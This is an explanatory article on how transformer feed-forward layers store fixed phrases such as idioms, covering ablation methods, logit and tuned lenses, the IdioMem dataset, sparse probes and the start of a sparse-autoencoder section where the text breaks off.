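# How transformer feed-forward layers store fixed phrases: in a few neurons or across many

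## What it means for a phrase to be stored in a few neurons or in many

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "once upon a", it will almost always rank "time" first. Grammar allows other endings, such as "once upon a hill", and Poe's "The Raven" opens "Once upon a midnight dreary". The model learned to prefer "time" from its training text, where the phrase recurs in one form, and what it learned must be stored somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

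Much of the search for where a model stores a phrase has focused on its feed-forward layers and the neurons inside them. The completion may depend on a handful of neurons that a researcher could identify and perhaps switch off, or on small contributions from thousands, in which case no small group of neurons accounts for it. Researchers built most of the available methods to study facts ("the capital of France is") and long memorised passages, but a phrase with a single expected last word is the simplest case to study.

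### How a feed-forward layer adds to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "a" comes to reflect "once" and "upon". The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP or FFN) then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

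After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix, which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The final probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

The output of a feed-forward layer is itself a sum. If h is the layer's input at one position, then

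FFN(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ(h) vᵢ

where i runs over the layer's neurons. The activation aᵢ(h) is a single number that depends on the input. In the older design it is f(kᵢ · h), so that the neuron compares h with a fixed vector kᵢ and passes the result through a nonlinear function f. The output vector vᵢ does not depend on the input at all. A neuron can therefore add more or less of one direction to the residual stream, and nothing else.

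Since everything adds up, each neuron's share of a logit is easy to compute. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the direct contribution of neuron i to the logit of a target token as

aᵢ(h) (vᵢ · u_target)

where u_target is the target's vector in the output matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call the factor in brackets a static score and the activation a dynamic coefficient. A neuron may favour "time" permanently, in other words, and make no difference until some input switches it on. To find its share in the lead of "time" over "midnight", one puts the difference of the two tokens' vectors in place of u_target.

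The formula leaves out a rescaling that the model applies just before the output matrix. More seriously, it counts only direct effects. A neuron in the third layer may add nothing directly to the logit of "time" and still be essential, because a neuron in the ninth layer responds to its output.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so "a few" means a few out of 36,864. Current models have many more, and their feed-forward layers are gated, meaning that each neuron's activation is the product of two linear projections of the input, only one of which passes through the nonlinear function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the formula for models of the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In all four, each neuron still has one activation and one fixed output vector, so the sum above holds. But a neuron with a closed gate still contributes a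 little, because the gate function is slightly negative there rather than zero. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), these nominally closed neurons dampen what the previous layer has just added. A gated layer therefore makes many small contributions whatever the text, which makes it harder to treat small contributions as a sign of distributed storage.

### Key-value memories

The idea that these neurons might store phrases comes mostly from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper builds on the fact that the feed-forward equation has nearly the form of a lookup. The vector kᵢ acts as a key, which the input matches to some degree, and vᵢ acts as the value that a good match retrieves. On this reading, a neuron stores "once upon a time" if its key matches text ending in "once upon a" and its value favours "time" as the next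 word.

Geva and colleagues tested the keys and values separately in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. For the values, the researchers multiplied each output vector by the output matrix and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. It almost never did up to the tenth layer. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times better than chance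 (0.0004%).

Some of the matches look very much like stored phrases. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its fifty strongest triggers, such as "owing in large", continue with "part". Another, in layer 16, promotes "line" and responds to "ship of the".

The same paper also contains the best early evidence against the idea that each phrase is stored in a single neuron. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word like "the" or "of", and in 43% of cases the input was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that very common patterns may be "cached" in individual neurons, while the rest require combining the outputs of several neurons. "Once upon a" is short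 and common, so it would be a candidate for caching. But this is a conjecture based on correlational evidence, since a neuron can fire on a phrase and promote its ending without the prediction depending on that neuron.

### Superposition

Experts found several patterns per neuron, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* using very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can use overlapping directions if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

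When features share neurons, they can interfere with each other, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of any other feature present at the same time. Features that hardly ever occur together interfere very little, so a model with many dimensions can fit in far more features than it has neurons. For example, "Once upon a" and a line of Python seldom appear together, so a model loses little by storing them in the same neurons.

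Under superposition, a neuron that helps produce "time" may have several other functions, so switching it off damages those too. The phrase may also correspond to a pattern of activity across many neurons, none of which seems related to fairy tales when examined alone. It is unclear whether the theory predicts superposition for "Once upon a time", because the phrase is common compared with other phrases but makes up a small share of all text. Superposition is most useful for rare features, while frequent ones may get cleaner directions of their own.

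### One lead, four kinds of storage

Suppose, for example, that the logit for "time" is 4 higher than the logit for "midnight", that feed-forward neurons produce the entire difference, and that their contributions add together.

In case A, one neuron supplies the entire lead of 4. In case B, 400 neurons supply 0.01 each. Removing the ten largest contributors reduces the lead in case A to 0 (nine of the ten contributed nothing), so "time" no longer wins. In case B, the lead drops only to 3.9, a change too small to notice in the output. Keeping only those ten instead leaves the full lead of 4 in case A and a lead of 0.1 in case B.

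In case C, ten neurons supply 4 each, for a lead of 40. With up to nine of them removed, "time" still wins by at least 4. Someone who tested neurons one at a time would find that removing any one of them didn't change the prediction, and might well report that the phrase is spread across the network, when it is stored in only ten of 37,000 neurons. In case D, a single neuron supplies all 4, as in case A, but removing it destroys nearly every other prediction along with "once upon a time", so it would be odd to say that the phrase is stored there.

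| Case | Contributions to the lead | Intact lead | Ten largest removed | Only the ten largest kept | Other text after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 neuron × 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | unharmed |
| B | 400 neurons × 0.01 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | unharmed |
| C | 10 neurons × 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | unharmed |
| D | 1 neuron × 4, used everywhere | 4 | 0 | 4 | badly damaged |

### Four tests

Case A differs from case B in *necessity*, meaning that the model should lose the target when the chosen neurons are removed. Case D shows that necessity is not enough. *Specificity* is also required, meaning that the same removal should leave other phrases and ordinary text unaffected. *Sufficiency* means that the chosen neurons can produce the target without the others. Each result also needs a *comparison with random sets of equal size*, because removing any part of a network tends to do some harm. A phrase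 counts as localised if a small set of neurons passes all four tests, and as distributed if it depends on many neurons that each contribute little.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the random comparison into their definition of necessity. They take the model's accuracy after removing a random set, subtract its accuracy after removing the chosen set, and divide by the accuracy of the intact model. The comparison can support or undermine a result. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), resetting 256 selected neurons shifted the gap between two answers by 24.7%, while resetting 256 matched random neurons shifted it by 0.1%. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), however, one form of removal lowered the models' performance by an average of 7.88% with the selected units and 5.82% with random ones. Without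 the random comparison, the 7.88% drop would look like a finding about grammar.

Case D is also a practical concern. Li and Subramani searched five models for the parts responsible for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When they worked with whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, removing a task's own parts hurt it hardly more than removing the parts found for other tasks; by one method of selection, the difference was 0.7 percentage points. With individual neurons, it was 29.4 points. Neurons were therefore much more specific to a task, but the neurons selected varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of those selected for one example were among those that recurred in at least half of the examples. The neurons found using one sentence containing "once upon a" may therefore differ from those the model uses in another sentence containing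 the phrase.

A test of sufficiency should measure the target's lead over its strongest rival, as well as whether the target comes first. In case B, the ten surviving neurons keep "time" first with a lead of 0.1, or odds of about 1.1 to 1, so they would pass a test that checked only the top token. The small lead shows the problem, as does the random comparison, because any other ten of the 400 would do equally well. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives another reason to measure the lead. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the final rescaling then inflates every logit together, which makes the target's own logit a poor guide to the damage.

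Oskin ran tests of this kind on a model he trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture, using ordinary text rather than text chosen for fixed phrases. He counted attention channels as well as neurons, for a total of 46,080 components. At the median, 53 components accounted for 90% of a confident prediction. Removing the top 13 changed the prediction, and a set of 8 found by search was enough to produce it with everything else at that position set to zero. Eight random components did not produce the prediction in any of the 115 cases. These results are much closer to case A or C than to case B. The searches also showed a good deal of redundancy, since about a fifth of the pairs of sets found from different starting points for the same prediction had no components in common.

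Oskin's count, however, depends on which total he divides by. Real contributions, unlike those in the toy example, have both signs and mostly cancel. He divides by the net total, which gives a count of 53 components. Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives 23,971 for the same predictions. He argues that the contributions that cancel are general upkeep of the residual stream and not part of the answer. Whether or not he is right, the same measurements can give a count in the dozens or in the tens of thousands, so a claim that storage is distributed means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

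### Zero ablation, mean ablation, and removals that fail

Removing a neuron, or ablating it, means replacing its activation with another number. Zero ablation sets aᵢ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a sample of reference text. Suppose that the neuron in case A has an activation of 2 on "once upon a" and that each unit of activation adds 2 logits to the lead. Zero ablation removes the neuron's whole contribution of 4 logits. If the neuron's average over ordinary text is 1.5, mean ablation removes only 1 logit and leaves a lead of 3. Mean ablation is arguably the better test for a phrase-specific memory, because it measures what the neuron adds on this phrase beyond what it adds on average.

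Setting activations to zero is also rougher than replacing them with their average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that later components take their input from the shared residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant part can push that input outside the range they normally handle. How much the choice matters depends on the model. The study of syntactic agreement compared the performance drops under both methods and found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often not close to zero. Much of the work on single neurons uses GPT-2, so it is worth checking which method a result relies on.

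An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that storage is distributed. Case C shows one reason, and another is that the rest of the network can make up the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when attention layers were knocked out during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation, imperfect and noisy, after removing single attention heads on general text. In Oskin's model, the target's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions. If the lead behaved the same way, removing the one neuron in case A would reduce it from 4 to about 2, so "time" would still win and a memory stored entirely in one neuron would look distributed.

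Ahmad and colleagues think "repair" is the wrong word. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that account for 53 to 57% of the verdict. Many later components act as counterweights, which push against the verdict in the intact model and push less in proportion as the neurons' signal weakens. Ablating the neurons therefore also reduces the opposition to them, which makes them look less important than they were. A second test looked at the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to work out which of two names should complete a sentence. Seven of the ten heads they could check followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Neither task involves a fixed phrase, so it is an open question whether memorised phrases have counterweights too.

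A failed ablation can also mean that the experimenter removed the wrong neurons. The candidates usually come from a ranking, such as the attribution scores used to identify "knowledge neurons", which can miss neurons that matter. Evidence for case B must therefore be more positive than a failed ablation. As the experimenter removes more of the contributing neurons, the lead should shrink gradually, at about the same rate whichever go first, and vanish only when hundreds are gone. Most of those hundreds would probably belong to the layer's residual population, neurons with no identifiable role.

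## Choosing phrases a model can complete only from memory, and tracing their recall through the layers

A test of how a model stores phrases has to use phrases that the model could hardly complete except from memory. Otherwise, the model can finish a phrase correctly without having memorised it. Given "to get there fast, you can take this", it may well answer "road" because people take roads, and we would learn little about stored phrases from the neurons behind that answer.

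Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, used idioms as phrases a model can complete only from memory, and they say they were the first to do so. They compiled 814 idioms and followed the predicted words through the layers of two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word. They then zeroed feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 Medium to find which layers the recall depended on. Their results are informative about layers but much less so about individual neurons.

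### When a correct answer implies memory

Haviv and colleagues split each phrase into a prompt (every word but the last) and a target (the last word), and set two criteria. *Single target* means only one word can correctly follow the prompt, whatever ordinary text comes before the prompt. "Wine", "water" or "juice" would make sense after "crying over spilt", but only "milk" completes the idiom. *Irreducible prompt* means the target follows only from the whole prompt, so dropping or changing a word allows other endings. This rules out "it's raining cats and dogs", because a model that had never seen the phrase might still guess "dogs" from "cats".

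The criteria assume that general knowledge of language nearly always allows more than one completion. If only one word is right and nothing in the prompt gives it away, a model that produces that word has very probably memorised the link between the prompt and the word. Because the criteria refer only to the text, the same phrases can be used for any model. Earlier methods mostly defined memorised text by how a particular model behaved on it, which gave a different list for each model and sometimes for each training run.

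Correctly completing a phrase that meets the criteria is evidence that a model has memorised it, but a model may also have memorised phrases that don't meet them. "Break a leg" fails the single-target criterion because "break a" can also be followed by "window" or "promise", yet a model may still have memorised it. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model has no memory of a phrase either, since it may have memorised the phrase but ranked another word higher. Haviv and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

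### How well the 814 idioms meet the criteria

The idioms came from three existing datasets and the website of Education First, a language-teaching company. Three filters removed 55.7% of the collection. The first dropped idioms of fewer than four words, or 48.5% of the collection. For the second, the researchers gave four models (GPT-2 Medium, RoBERTa, T5 and ELECTRA) fragments of each prompt, one to four words long, and dropped the idiom if at least three of the models predicted the target from some fragment. This removed another 6.1%, including "go back to the drawing board". The third used GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together, to remove the 1.6% of idioms whose target was too close to a word in the prompt, such as "boys will be boys". The remaining 814 idioms make up the dataset, IdioMem, and average 4.7 words.

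Two of the three filters check whether the prompt is irreducible. Only the length filter addresses the single-target criterion, and only roughly. The released dataset file, *idiomem.jsonl*, marks "at the end of the day", "do the right thing" and "with a view to" as having passed. But "at the end of the" can also continue with "year", "war" or "road", and "with a view" can continue with "of". A model that answers "day" may just be choosing the most common of many plausible endings. The file also lists idioms in their dictionary form, such as "leave someone in the lurch", where ordinary text would have "him" or "her investors". A model may have memorized such an idiom and still fail to complete it because of the prompt's wording.

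The predictability filter also has a gap, because it removes an idiom only when all three models can complete it from a fragment. An idiom that only GPT-2 Medium can complete from two of its words stays in the dataset, even though Haviv and colleagues later zeroed neurons in that model. Anyone using IdioMem to look for neurons in a particular model would benefit from running that model on the fragments first.

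The file doesn't match the paper exactly, either. It has 852 lines and includes phrases that the paper lists as excluded, such as "take it or leave it", each flagged with the filters it failed. More than 80 lines are flagged, so fewer than 772 phrases passed, well short of the paper's 814. In the accompanying notes, Haviv and colleagues describe the repository as a work in progress.

The researchers counted an idiom as memorised if the model's top prediction was the target word, or the target's first token where the tokeniser splits the word. Of the 814 idioms, GPT-2 Medium completed 364 (44.7%) and GPT-2 Large 392 (48.2%). BERT base completed 230 and BERT large 305. The BERT prompts were followed by a blank and a full stop, to show that the missing word ended the sentence.

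*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tracked how BERT-type models come to represent idioms during training. An idiom's frequency alone did not explain when its representation settled. Its predictability also mattered, as did its decomposability, the degree to which its separate words contribute to the figurative meaning. (In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets, while nothing in "kick the bucket" corresponds to dying.) The study examined representations of meaning rather than recall of a last word, but its result is still a reason to measure whether a model has learned a phrase instead of inferring it from corpus counts. Other later work has also moved from completion to understanding. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues), for instance, pairs idioms in six languages with their meanings.

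### "Once upon a time" as a test phrase

"Once upon a time" has four words, so it would just pass the length filter. It meets the criteria less well, because "Once upon a" can also continue naturally with "midnight dreary", as in Poe, although a strict reader could find similar exceptions for most idioms.

The bigger worry is that "once upon a time" may not be irreducible. "Upon" is rare in modern prose outside a few set expressions, so "upon a" alone may make "time" the top prediction. It may not, because "upon a" also appears in phrases such as "wish upon a star" and "city upon a hill". If three of the four filter models predicted "time" from "upon a", the phrase would fail. The similarity filter could also apply, because "once" and "time" are related in meaning.

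Suppose that "time" leads its strongest rival by 4 logits after "once upon a" and by 3 after "upon a" alone. Three quarters of the lead would then come from the two-word pattern, and the neurons responsible would presumably respond to "upon a" in any sentence. Someone who traced the full lead to a handful of neurons might report finding where the model stores the fairy-tale opening, when they had found where it stores "upon a". The remedy is to test the fragment separately and credit the full phrase only with the difference, here 1 logit. "Make a mountain out of a molehill", which passed all the filters, needs this precaution much less, because almost anything could follow "out of a".

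### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To see when a model arrives at "milk", Haviv and colleagues looked at the residual stream after every layer. Normally only the last layer's residual stream meets the output matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier. If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at the last position of the prompt, and E is the output matrix, then

p_ℓ = softmax(E h_ℓ)

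where softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The result is a full set of predictions for each layer, as if the model had stopped there. From each set the researchers took two numbers for the word under study, namely its probability and its rank, where rank 0 is the top of the list.

In the illustration, the final prediction after "crying over spilt" gives "milk" a probability of 0.7 and "blood" 0.03. When an earlier layer is decoded instead, the fragments "unden" and "streng" rank highest. They appear because the output matrix was never trained to decode vectors from that layer, so they aren't poor guesses at how the sentence might end.

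The method's main weakness is that it reads every layer with the output matrix, which training fits to the last layer. Earlier layers can encode information in other directions. A low rank for "milk" in layer 3 can mean that the model has not yet retrieved the word, or that it has retrieved it in a form that only later layers can use. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. In early layers, the residual stream still contains much of the current token's vector, so these readings partly reflect that token.

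The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an attempt to correct for the difference in encoding. It inserts a learned translation between the layer and the output matrix:

p_ℓ = softmax(E (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ, which are trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction while the model itself stays frozen. Because the translation is trained to anticipate the final answer, it may pick up information in the residual stream that the model has not yet used. An early appearance of "milk" under the tuned lens therefore shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the layer retrieved it. Haviv and colleagues used the direct projection throughout, so their early-layer results need the most caution.

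### Early layers raise the rank, later layers the probability

They compared the idioms each model completed correctly with the idioms it got wrong and with Wikipedia snippets of similar length. In every group, they tracked the rank of the model's final prediction through the layers, whether or not that prediction was correct. The final prediction always ends at rank 0 because it is by definition the top-ranked word, so the groups can differ only in how its rank changes before then.

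The models recalled memorised idioms in two stages, which Haviv and colleagues call *candidate promotion* and *confidence boosting*. In GPT-2 Medium, the predicted word started at an average rank of about 6,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000, compared with 3,000 for non-memorised predictions. In GPT-2 Large the figures were 3,000 and 1,500. During the first stage, the word climbed towards the top rank while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 Large this stage lasted until layer 20 of 36, when the probability was still below 0.1. In the second stage, the probability rose sharply, reaching more than 0.6 in all four models, against about 0.2 for the other two groups. In those groups the stages were less pronounced and often overlapped.

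Rarity explains little of why memorised words start further down the ranking, since the correlation between a word's starting rank and its frequency was weak in all four models (between −0.22 and 0.15). The researchers suggest that early layers pick up short local patterns, such as common word pairs, which help with ordinary text, whereas the model cannot complete an idiom until it has processed the whole prompt.

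The late jump in probability looks robust, because it appeared in all seven clusters into which the researchers sorted GPT-2 Medium's memorised idioms. The early climb is less consistent. In the largest cluster, with 55% of the idioms, the target started near the top of the list, so a minority that started very far down must account for most of the average starting rank of 6,000. If the 55% began at rank 100, for example, the rest would have to average about 13,000. The initial gap between memorised and other predictions is also much smaller on a logarithmic scale.

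A more serious concern is that the profile may reflect confidence rather than memory. A model should finish an idiom with a higher probability than a Wikipedia snippet whether or not it has memorised the idiom, because the idiom has one right ending and the snippet has many. A prediction that ends at 0.6 has to rise more steeply somewhere than one that ends at 0.2. Haviv and colleagues trained simple classifiers on different parts of the profile to tell memorised from non-memorised idioms, a task on which guessing would score 50%. Comparing the classifiers' accuracies shows how much the earlier layers add.

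| Model | Probability in all layers | Probability in the last layer only | Rank in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 84.6% | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 84.0% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| BERT base | 84.2% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| BERT large | 77.6% | 74.2% | 64.5% |

Most of the separation comes from the final probability, which can be read without looking inside the model. The earlier layers add between 0.7 and 6.5 percentage points. Rank, the measure that defines candidate promotion, separates the groups only weakly, and adding it to the probabilities made the classifiers slightly worse. A better comparison group would have been predictions that are just as confident but need no memory, such as the next item in a list that the prompt has repeated twice. If those showed the same two stages, the profile would indicate confidence in general.

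The method may also contribute to the late rise. The projection formula in the paper omits the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before its output matrix, and the residual stream vector usually grows longer from layer to layer. Doubling the vector's length turns a lead of 1 logit into a lead of 2, and odds of 2.7 to 1 into 7.4 to 1, even if the layer adds no information about the answer. This effect can't explain the whole rise, because Wikipedia snippets pass through the same layers and end at 0.2.

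Haviv and colleagues conclude that models store and retrieve memorised information in their early layers, which is a stronger claim than the profile supports. A rising rank shows when the target starts to become readable through the output matrix, which may be well after the model has retrieved it. "Early" is also a loose term if it includes layer 20 of 36. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the key-value study by Geva and colleagues, in whose 16-layer model the output vectors almost never favoured the right next word before the eleventh layer. The two findings are compatible if the lower layers mainly recognise the word sequence and the upper layers write the answer, in which case neither group of layers stores the phrase alone.

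### Memorised facts follow a similar course

The same researchers repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium with factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". Facts fit the criteria less well than idioms because many can be guessed (a man called Federico López was probably born in a Spanish-speaking country) and most can be worded in several ways. The researchers therefore used a dataset already filtered to remove easily guessed items, and kept only statements that ended in the blank and had a single listed answer. This left 17,855 statements covering 22 kinds of relation. GPT-2 Medium completed 786 of them (4.4%), a tenth of its success rate on idioms.

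The 786 facts also showed the two stages, with the answer's probability rising quickly once it neared the top of the ranking at about layer 16 of 24. But in the last two layers the probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Haviv and colleagues attributed this to rival answers that were also correct. They checked 100 statements by hand and found that 82 had more than one correct continuation among the top five predictions. This explains why the final probability was low, but not why it was fairly high at layer 22 and fell in the next two layers. After the fall, a correctly recalled fact had about the same probability as the continuation of an ordinary stretch of Wikipedia. This is a reason to use idioms in research on neurons, since an idiom has a single strong target and a drop in its probability after an ablation is easy to see.

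### Zeroing ten neurons, or all the others

The lens shows only what a layer's residual stream looks like. To find out which layers recall depends on, the researchers took 100 of the idioms that GPT-2 Medium had completed and zeroed neurons in one, two or three consecutive layers at a time. They ranked the 4,096 neurons in each layer by the size of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream, which is its absolute activation times the length of its output vector, |aᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖. One version of the experiment zeroed each layer's ten highest-ranked neurons, which they call dominant, and the other zeroed all the rest.

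Zeroing the rest in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect then fell steeply over the first ten layers and more gently after that. Zeroing them in layers 2 to 4 together lowered the target's rank by 60 places on average. In the upper layers, zeroing rarely changed the prediction, though removing three middle or upper layers lowered the target's probability by up to 33%.

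The paper shows the percentages for the ten dominant neurons only as shades in a heat map, but the text and appendix give the main results. Zeroing just these ten in the first layer also destroyed recall, and the target fell by more than 6,000 places. The effect was smaller in every other layer. From layer 11 upwards, the target stayed in first place.

The experiment isn't evidence for distributed storage, and Haviv and colleagues don't claim that it is. Outside the first layer, the ten strongest neurons do seem to matter fairly little and the rest a great deal, as one would expect if thousands of small contributions carried the phrase.

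"The rest" is 4,086 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, or 99.76%. (The other ten make up 0.24%, though the paper gives 0.1%.) Zeroing the rest in three layers removes 12,258 neurons and leaves 30, which is close to deleting the layers. The damage therefore shows that the layers are needed, but not how many of their neurons are.

The ranking is an even greater problem, because it ignores the target. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of "milk" depends on the direction of its output vector as well as the size. The ranking can therefore place a neuron with a large output at right angles to "milk", which contributes nothing directly, above one with a small output pointing towards "milk". Suppose that a single neuron in layer 5 supplies the idiom's entire lead, but its output is only the fiftieth largest in the layer. Zeroing the top ten leaves the prediction intact, and zeroing the rest destroys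 it. Both results would be the same if 400 neurons of modest size supplied the lead in equal parts. The experiment cannot distinguish storage in one neuron from storage across hundreds unless the crucial neurons happen to be among the ten largest. Oskin's searches showed that, for ordinary text, a small set can be enough when the choice of neurons depends on the target.

The ten dominant neurons were clearly necessary only in the first layer, and the paper doesn't show whether they were specific to recall there. It describes no comparison with ten random neurons, and no test of whether the same removals spoil ordinary text. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so disabling the first layer's strongest neurons could plausibly ruin any prediction, which would make them an instance of case D. The researchers also used zero ablation in a GPT-2 model, where mean ablation can give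 quite different results. The paper doesn't specify whether they intervened only at the last word of the prompt or at every word, which would be much more disruptive.

Ordinary text would also have helped interpret the decline from lower to upper layers. Damage in layer 2 passes through 22 further layers, each working from a distorted input, while damage in layer 23 passes through only one. Some decline is therefore likely for any prediction, memorised or not. The upper layers may still hold the target even though removing three of them has little effect, because eleven others above layer 10 remain intact. If each of those could supply the target, removing three at a time would never reveal it, just as removing one neuron at a time reveals nothing in case C.

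## Finding what responds to a phrase: single neurons, combinations and learned features

Haviv and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their output, regardless of the idiom. The simplest way to find neurons connected with one particular phrase is to run a large amount of text through the model, record every neuron's activation at every token, and keep the neurons that fire on the phrase. The researcher then checks that these neurons don't fire on near variants, such as "twice upon a time" and "once upon a hill".

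These two variants test different neurons, because the model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. Every neuron therefore has the same activation at "a" whether the text continues with "time" or "hill", so "once upon a hill" can only test neurons that fire on the last word. Those neurons fire too late to help predict "time", though they may help predict the comma after it. Neurons that help predict "time" have to be active at "a" or earlier, and "twice upon a" tests those.

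Any one phrase is also rare, which makes neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose "once upon a" occurs 10 times in a million tokens, and a neuron fires on all 10 occurrences and on one in a thousand of the other tokens. The neuron is silent on 99.9% of the other tokens, but it still fires about 1,010 times in total, and only about 1% of those firings are on "once upon a".

### Single neurons

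Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) ran a search of this kind in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function sets every negative input to zero, so each neuron is either on or off, and the researchers recorded only whether each neuron was on.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues point out that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, so a neuron that responds only to an obscure idiom could easily look dead.

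They found that some live neurons in the same early layers detect particular tokens. To count as a detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens (five at most) had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of a single word.

The researchers also found detectors for three-token sequences, the length of "once upon a". They used a looser rule here, which allowed one neuron to cover up to 50 sequences. A neuron that detects a single rare token could also qualify if the token appeared in no more than 50 different contexts in the sample. A three-token detector may therefore not be dedicated to one phrase. The pattern also doesn't hold for every OPT model. The 350-million-parameter model, which applies its normalisation after each block instead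 of before, had no dead neurons and no comparable sparsity.

Neurons in early layers can also respond to much more than the last few words. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that depend on the character of the surrounding text. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A neuron that fires on "once upon a" may likewise be responding to children's stories rather than the phrase, which could be tested by putting the phrase in an unrelated text, such as a tax letter. Gibson found these neurons using the model's weights and a single sample text, including some neurons that did not fire on that text. This is an advantage over searching a corpus, which can only find neurons that fire on something in it.

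### Combinations of neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that recognise 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present in the text from the activations of at most k neurons. Lowering k shows how few neurons are enough to detect a feature. Across all the features they studied, the researchers varied k from 256 down to 1, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

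For the compound words, the negative examples shared one word with the target, much like our variants of "once upon a time". For "social security", they would contain "social" followed by a different word, or "security" preceded by one. Many single neurons distinguished the target from these examples almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 would have thought the neuron was specific to German.

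Several unselective neurons can identify a phrase together. Suppose that three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security". Each also reaches 3 on many other sequences, but no other sequence activates more than one of them. Their sum is 6 on "social security" and at most 3 on anything else, so a threshold of 5 identifies the phrase without error. This is an example of superposition, which suits phrases particularly well because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

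The researchers acknowledge that a probe needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition. One neuron might respond to "once" earlier in the text and another to "upon a", and a probe would need both even if each had a single, clear role. The probe is also limited to the smallest set of neurons that works, so it can leave out others that carry the same information and may use only three neurons to recognise a phrase even when three hundred respond to it.

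### How a sparse autoencoder learns a feature

A probe needs a list of phrases to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its own set of features from the model's activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

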